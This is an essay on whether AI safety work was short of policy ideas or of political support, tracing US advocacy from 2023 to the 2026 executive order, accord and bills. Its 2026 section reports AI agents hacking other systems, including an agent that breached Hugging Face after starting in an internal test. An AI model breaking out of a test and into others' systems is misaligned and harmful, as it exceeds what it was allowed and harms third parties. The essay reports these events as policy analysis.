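A lawyer could probably write either document in a few weeks. Other entries on the list needed more research first. The Center for AI Policy wanted to make frontier developers carry insurance, but Green-Lowe admitted that the center never decided how much coverage to require or which harms a policy could exclude. He knew of no paper with concrete estimates of the cost and time needed to build monitoring features into chips. He also questioned a proposal to ban autonomous weapons lighter than 400 grams, because the figure seemed to come from an 1868 declaration on exploding musket balls.

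An advocate who took the insurance idea to Senator Kennedy would have been asked for specifics and had none. The list is therefore evidence of too little policy development as well as too little advocacy, and critics of the 2017 advice can cite it as readily as those who think ideas were plentiful.

Green-Lowe's experience shows why drafting is useful as research. When his staff presented their model bill, people often asked which department should run the new office it proposed. The standards agency NIST seemed the obvious choice, but NIST employees told them that it was not a regulator and did not want to enforce safety rules. A literature review would probably not have revealed this objection. The staff concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office, which Mitt Romney and his co-sponsors also proposed in December 2024.

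### Three reasons for waiting

Green-Lowe answered three arguments for putting off advocacy. The first, which developed from Flynn's, was that nobody yet knew which policies would help. He replied that deep uncertainty is appropriate when a field is beginning, but that by 2025 researchers understood the problem well enough to justify some basic rules. He wanted developers to have to consult someone else, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. A chief executive who releases a model early gains much of the profit and bears little of the harm, so a second opinion should improve the decision.

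He estimated that a strict regime would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. If it had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life were worth $1 million, the expected benefit would be

0.001 × 10⁹ × $1 million = $1 trillion.

The comparison looks overwhelming because it includes only good outcomes. If the same law had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe of that size, for example by shifting development to a less careful country, the expected benefit would disappear. Green-Lowe thought this danger was small. He argued that companies already pay high rents and taxes to stay in places such as Silicon Valley, and that their staff would not willingly move their families to China. This is a good answer to the threat that firms will leave, but a less complete one to the worry that foreign competitors will catch up, which he treated as a political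 difficulty for advocates to manage.

The second argument was that the community was not yet good at politics. He granted that a rude or openly partisan advocate could do harm, but he thought from experience that about four hours of training could teach most people to avoid partisan language. He had already argued that advocates improve mainly through practice.

The third was a shortage of experienced people, which he proposed to address by spending money. Recruiters would find candidates for a fee of about 20% of a new employee's salary. Grants lasting several years would attract lobbyists with families and mortgages, who are reluctant to join a group that may close within months. This is a sensible reply to the old complaint that the community had too few suitable members.

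Green-Lowe also estimated how long federal rules would take. He thought that if Congress received a bill with massive support in May 2025, the rules might take effect by October 2027. But no such support existed, and building it could take three years, so he considered 2030 more realistic. California moved faster, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that works on state laws, helped as one of the bill's co-sponsors. The law supports Green-Lowe's claim that advocacy can succeed, although its backers already had a committed legislative sponsor in Scott Wiener.

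### The Center for AI Policy

Thomas Larsen, one of the three people who had proposed "buying time" in November 2022, co-founded the Center for AI Policy in 2023. It set out to persuade Congress to pass a strong safety law and said openly that it was worried about catastrophe.

Its model bill would have required licences for advanced AI, with evaluations by independent auditors. It also covered hardware security, developers' liability and emergency powers. An Office of Standards would have updated the compute thresholds as the technology changed. To make it harder for companies to capture the regulator, the bill required the agency to publish any exceptions it granted and gave citizens a right to challenge its decisions. The field had lacked this kind of text when the Senate asked for proposals in 2023.

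In two years the Center held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more powers. The Center also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and in 2025 it promoted smaller measures on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning by frontier developers. Congress did not adopt the licensing scheme. Tristan Williams, who wrote reports for the Center, acknowledged that nobody really knew how much difference it had made, since it was mostly building relationships for later use.

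The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on long-term risks, gave the Center for AI Policy several grants, but most of the community's institutional donors refused. Green-Lowe opened his series with an appeal for money, warning that the Center would have to close within 30 days. In June 2025, the Center stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve to review federal bills confidentially and support a network of volunteers. It said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or at least $900,000, to restart.

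Williams at first saw the closure more or less as proof that donors disliked advocacy, but he later moderated that view. People who knew the funders told him that the Center's own mistakes had mattered more. It had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. A funder could therefore favour advocacy and still reject this group, although none of the people Williams consulted thought it had done more harm than good.

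### What the funders' choices show

Funders have explained little about the Center in public, so most accounts of their reasons are second-hand. Williams heard two general worries, that an unimpressive group might use up the limited time officials give to the subject, and that a clumsy one might entrench a bad policy or turn one party against AI safety. He thought the first was exaggerated, because a congressman who attends one event often becomes more willing to attend the next. He took the second more seriously but thought funders had set the bar too high.

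Green-Lowe argued that most of the funders' staff came from academic research and so found it easier to see the value of a paper than of a meeting. He may be right, but his own application had been rejected, which would incline him to think so. The best direct evidence of the funders' reasons is Muehlhauser's 2020 explanation that Open Philanthropy often couldn't tell whether a policy would help. By 2023 Muehlhauser had twelve tentative policy ideas, so uncertainty about goals cannot fully explain a refusal in 2025.

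Open Philanthropy did fund some advocacy. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, it made large grants to both the charitable arm of Americans for Responsible Innovation and the arm that can lobby freely. The group works on present harms as well as catastrophic ones, and with both parties. Open Philanthropy may have preferred a broad organisation with experienced staff to a small one that spoke mainly about catastrophe.

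Williams guessed that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of spending on AI safety, or $20 million out of $800 million a year, with a likely range of 1% to 15%. The total includes technical research, which is expensive, so the percentage cannot be compared with Green-Lowe's ratio for governance staff. Counts taken from grant databases can also be misleading. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, an appeal to fund advocacy instead, found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. A commenter named at least five more, each above $1 million, and the post's author conceded that searching for the word "policy" was a weak method. As far as the author knew, though, the added recipients were all charities, which can do only limited lobbying.

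### The case from Paris

In July 2026 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, made a similar argument in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He warned readers that he had "skin in this game", since his organisation does the kind of work he wanted donors to support. He cites Green-Lowe in a footnote for his figure of 3.6 researchers per advocate, so it is not a separate count. Segerie would prefer one advocate per researcher, or even three.

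His main claim is that governments and companies leave known safety measures unused because few decision-makers have heard why they matter. For example, firms that make DNA to order could check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Experts have recommended this check for years, and the US government's AI plan mentions it, but it was still not compulsory. He also cites the non-profit SaferAI's rating of AI companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 35%. A company that combined the best practices from across the industry would have scored 59%.

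That second number shows how much companies could improve by copying one another, but no company's current practice would earn the remaining 41 points. Researchers may already know how to earn some of those points and may have to invent ways to earn the rest.

Segerie quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a technical safety group, to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt had guessed that the risk of an AI takeover was about 45% if the world carried on roughly as it was, and 7% under a strong international agreement. He has since raised the second figure to 19%. Even if these guesses are right, they don't measure how much another hundred advocates would increase the chance of getting an agreement.

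Segerie estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He bases this on his own meetings, mainly in Europe and at international bodies, but Green-Lowe found much the same in Washington. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a congressman's local office asked Green-Lowe for material explaining what a data centre was.

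Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter pointed out that people can discuss the danger without using that word, and found with the help of an AI model that about 7% of the submissions raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie then reread the most relevant ones and counted about nine that mentioned extinction or permanent human disempowerment. The corrected counts still support his point that few submissions mentioned extinction, but they suggest that more raised loss of control than his first search indicated.

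The message seems to be spreading. Segerie reports that 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number was doubling every five and a half months. That rate can only describe a recent stretch, because over the whole period it would have multiplied the number more than a hundredfold. Growth from a handful to 40 is closer to one doubling a year. The trend also does not show how much advocates contributed, since AI became far more capable during those years.

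The best example of what one advocate can do is Samuel Buteau, who was the only person working in Canada for the campaign group ControlAI. Segerie says Buteau brought together members of parliament from several parties to sign a public statement and set off hearings on superintelligence. In France, a video on superintelligence reached five million views, but CeSIA's concrete policy successes came from in-person meetings. Neither case has a comparison group. But if one person can start parliamentary hearings, the first few advocates in a neglected country are probably worth more than a few more researchers in a crowded field.

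Segerie also cites a survey of AI safety leaders from the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, in which respondents named advocacy, policy and governance as top priorities. This suggests that leaders in the community had moved somewhat away from the caution of 2017. The survey doesn't settle the argument about staffing, because "policy and governance" includes research, and attendees can agree on a priority without shifting any money to it.

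### What advocates should ask for

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that raising awareness can backfire when advocates have no concrete proposals. In Segerie's summary of the objection, people alarmed about powerful AI may respond by joining the race or founding a new laboratory, as OpenAI's founders did. Segerie replies that advocates now have clear requests, such as enforcing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and supporting state laws. That is a fair answer for 2026, but advocates had far fewer such requests in early 2023, at least in Washington, so Ngo's warning would have applied more strongly to a large campaign then.

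Dean Ball, who criticised SB 1047, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that early action will lock the wrong approach into law. According to Segerie, Ball also thinks the US government is too incompetent and self-interested to be trusted with strong powers. Segerie attributes the disagreement mainly to Ball's lower estimate of the chance of disaster. If that chance is close to 50%, Segerie argues, inaction is much more dangerous than a flawed law. But a high risk only justifies a law that reduces it, and Ball would still distrust the government even if he accepted Segerie's estimate.

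Ball also disputes the idea that officials haven't heard the case. After a summit in Delhi, he reported that many knew about artificial general intelligence and dismissed it as an American imperialist idea. More meetings with the same sort of advocate might not persuade them. Segerie suggests sending advocates who are independent of American companies, and notes that Ball himself changed some minds in Delhi with a report.

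Advocates also need research on their own methods. A professional advocate who replied to Segerie described a trial with about 3,500 participants in which the group Social Change Lab tested messages about eleven possible harms from AI. People raised job loss most readily, but it was among the weakest harms at making them willing to act. Reading about AI in warfare increased concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. An advocate who relied on common sense would probably have chosen the less effective message in both cases.

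Green-Lowe wrote that reasonable people could no longer claim to be radically uncertain about whether AI needed regulation. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, agreed that governments should act but was much less sure what they should do. He wrote the piece in 2025 as a guest of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that takes seriously the prospect of superintelligence within a few years. He called near-term AI policy "confusing", and there were only a few specific measures he was entirely comfortable with.

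He also had doubts about export controls, the community's clearest early success. A larger American lead might leave more time for safety work and push China towards an agreement, but it might also convince the United States that it could win without an agreement. More than two years after ChatGPT's release, people at AI Futures, who expected advanced AI soon, still disagreed about which effect was stronger, and so about whether one of the main existing policies was good or bad.

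Marsh nevertheless made educating the government his first priority, because he thought only a handful of people across its three branches understood the situation. He proposed a small joint committee of Congress with its own expert staff and the power to summon company leaders. He also wanted a register of advanced chips, which he thought officials could begin under the Defense Production Act. Finally, he wanted equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Advocates could have asked for the committee and the register immediately, but engineers still had to design the equipment.

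## 2026: a second round of government demand

In 2026 officials again wanted to know what to do about frontier AI. By then the long-term-risk community had done three more years of work on evaluations, audits and licensing. If a lack of detailed ideas had held back regulation in 2023, this work should have led to faster or firmer rules, but if the problem had instead been a lack of political support, even detailed proposals should have stalled again.

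### What renewed official interest

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic at first gave only about 50 organisations access. On 17 April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who was leading the administration's AI policy work, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

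AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, then began breaking into other people's systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after starting in an internal test of hacking ability. By 10 September Anthropic had disclosed four hacking incidents of its own, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

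After governments lost interest in safety, Whittlestone wrote that a stunning new capability or a high-profile failure might revive their interest. She advised her colleagues to prepare blueprints for regulation that was not yet politically possible.

Not everyone had prepared. Segerie, the head of CeSIA, admitted in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that in the Mythos moment "we made mistakes and were too slow", though he did not list the mistakes. In his meetings with ministers' advisers, Mythos made people more concerned about cyberattacks but seldom about anything else, and some asked whether it was just hype. He now wants organisations to have both their analysis and their relationships ready before the next crisis. The slowness is consistent with his view that the field has too few advocates, as he thinks perhaps five people in France do this work. But if analysis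 wasn't ready in time, policy development was also in short supply, a problem he plays down in his general argument.

### The June executive order

Trump signed his executive order on 2 June, within about two months of the Mythos announcement. Biden's order came eleven months after ChatGPT's release, but it required developers to report to the government, while Trump's only invites them to cooperate.

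Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based only on their cyber capabilities. The section on frontier models states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

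An early, unsigned draft of the order would have made the vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware, and a later one gave the government 90 days. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying he disliked parts of it and did not want to weaken the United States in its competition with China. Business Standard cites media reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised objections with Trump in person. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, describes the cut from 90 days to 30 as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

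This is good evidence that political support was the limiting factor in June, because officials had a stronger option and the president turned it down. But his support alone might not have been enough for a licensing system, which would almost certainly have needed a new law.

Whittlestone and Clark had proposed government testing in 2021, and Shevlane and his co-authors had explained in 2023 how test results could guide decisions on release. American officials had been testing models voluntarily since the Biden administration, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*. But the government lacked the staff to do much testing. The centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned within months. By November,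 according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

Some of the policy design was also missing. Officials finished the testing framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September. According to Mondaq, the order contains no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that an administration could use this kind of power against companies it was in conflict with. He had reason to worry, because the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over how the military could use its models. A lawyer could have drafted criteria for choosing partners before anyone asked for them.

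Britain got early access to new models in 2023 through voluntary promises from the companies. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that the administration wanted American systems secured before the companies shared new models with partners. If the report is right, a request from another government was enough to put Britain's access in doubt.

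### A one-page accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of oversight, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

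- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The document fits on one page, and the president called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

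The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In 2023 the White House took about eleven weeks to get from its first meeting with company heads to voluntary commitments, so the extra years of research did not make this kind of agreement noticeably quicker. They may have made it somewhat more demanding, because the 2023 commitments did not include auditors of a company's controls or a board committee. But outside audits had been familiar for years by then.

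Officials and the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to check the controls against.

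The accord also does not specify a common auditor or a testing method. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that the companies stressed the need to develop standards for auditing their safeguards, and will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI had no pass mark for its models in 2023, and the lack of standards in 2026 still had partly technical causes. But weak political support may have prolonged it. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits in California from 2026, and that deadline would have given companies a strong reason to settle the standards earlier.

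Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. The Force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). However, the accord is not a law that the Force could enforce.

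### Bills that would bind

Members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face breach even faster than the White House. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

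The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. SB 1047 had used the $100 million figure, and SB 53 had used the $500 million figure for a company's total revenue. Legislators in 2026 thus had earlier laws and bills to borrow from, unlike those in 2023.

But having text early is of limited use if nobody has checked it against the case at hand. The Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to third parties, whereas the agent at Hugging Face started in a test and used an unreleased model.

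The fullest plan for placing evaluators inside companies was the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that two Democrats and a Republican released in early December. It would have government evaluators test models before developers released them or used them internally. The Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model, and the federal testing centre could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it first among three serious bills on frontier AI. Brundage had suggested in his 2017 comment on Flynn's draft that developers might accept inspection in return for money or hardware. A related idea took nine years to reach a discussion draft, and most of the bill's new duties would begin only 18 months after it became law.

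The bill for compulsory audits was more developed. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act. The original version would also have stopped states from imposing new requirements for audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. In November Trahan rewrote it to leave stricter state laws in place. She also added audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, so the bill risked losing its Republican sponsor. The best-documented dispute was about the states' powers, and more research on audits would not have settled it.

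The third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Policy had reached the same conclusion about where to put a regulator by 2024. The sponsors may have reached it independently, but the choice of department, at least, no longer held up the drafting.

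The table compares the four measures, with related proposals from before 2026.

| Measure | Earlier proposal | Text in 2026 | Would it bind companies? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | Shevlane and co-authors, 2023 | Executive order of 2 June | No | In force as a voluntary scheme |
| Controls, outside auditors and board oversight | Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020 (audits) | One-page accord | No | First deadline on 31 December |
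| Evaluators inside companies | Brundage, 2017 (inspection) | SAFE AI Act | Yes | Discussion draft |
| Compulsory outside audits | SB 1047, 2024 | FRONTIER Act | Yes | Under revision |

The two measures that took effect needed only the president to act and companies to agree, while the two that would impose duties need Congress to pass them. All four had earlier versions, so the time spent on an idea does not explain which measures are binding.

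Congress also had a bill on mandatory testing before Mythos appeared. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced it in September 2025 to require tests of frontier models for loss of control, with penalties. More than six months later, Mythos gave officials a reason to act, but the administration chose voluntary testing and Congress did not pass the bill. In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require outside audits. None had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

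### Ideas or support?

Congress produced proposals faster in the second round than in the first. Romney and his colleagues introduced their bill on extreme risks two years after ChatGPT, whereas Congress had three detailed proposals less than five months after the Hugging Face disclosure. Earlier drafting probably helped, as the borrowed thresholds suggest. Yet the federal government adopted no new binding duty on frontier developers as strong as even the 2023 reporting rule. A lack of support explains this better than a lack of ideas.

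Much else had changed by 2026, which limits the comparison. Biden's officials were willing to compel reports, while Trump had campaigned against Biden's order and returned to office promising to leave the industry alone. A president like Biden might have used the same research to write stronger rules after Mythos. The weak order of June 2026 is therefore poor evidence of what the Senate would have done with a good draft in May 2023.

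Legislators had also seen an AI system cause trouble. Segerie borrows three conditions from the campaigner Holly Elmore for an event to change minds: people must already believe that such an event would show AI to be dangerous, they must recognise it quickly, and the next step must be obvious. A break-in by an AI agent meets these conditions better than a list of software flaws does. Writing shortly before the Hugging Face disclosure, Segerie doubted that a crisis would replace advocacy. Given the bills that followed, he seems to have been a little too pessimistic about Congress, although some of the sponsors had been interested in AI for years.

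AI developers asked for rules in both 2023 and 2026, so their requests cannot explain much of the difference between the two years. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In 2026 OpenAI asked for more money for the federal testing centre, and Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of AI. When the voluntary order appeared, Altman said it "gets the balance right", according to TechRadar's *New Trump executive order requests AI companies 'voluntarily' allow the White House*.

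Election money had become a bigger factor. Super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on campaigns, were active on AI in the 2026 midterms, and Hashim and colleagues report that this spending will likely be far greater in 2028. Safety advocates have super PACs too, so not all of the money is spent against regulation. But a legislator who backed a strict bill in 2026 had more reason to expect a well-funded opponent than one who did so in 2023.

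Voters still gave Congress a reason to act. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, so many voters may have been thinking of electricity bills. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than two dozen members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus that plans to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents.

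Even so, a bill on frontier AI would need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans to join it. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Democrats would then need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The chip bills show how quickly Congress can act when support rises suddenly and a bill has already been drafted. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. The scandal made the issue urgent, but congressional leaders were able to agree within about five weeks to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill because they already had a text to revise.

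The main shortage may therefore have changed between 2023 and 2026. In May 2023 several senators wanted a specific plan for frontier AI, and nobody gave them one. By December 2026 they had several plans, but not the votes to pass them over the president's objections. Politics blocked firm rules in 2026, but this does not show that it would have blocked a well-drafted bill in 2023.
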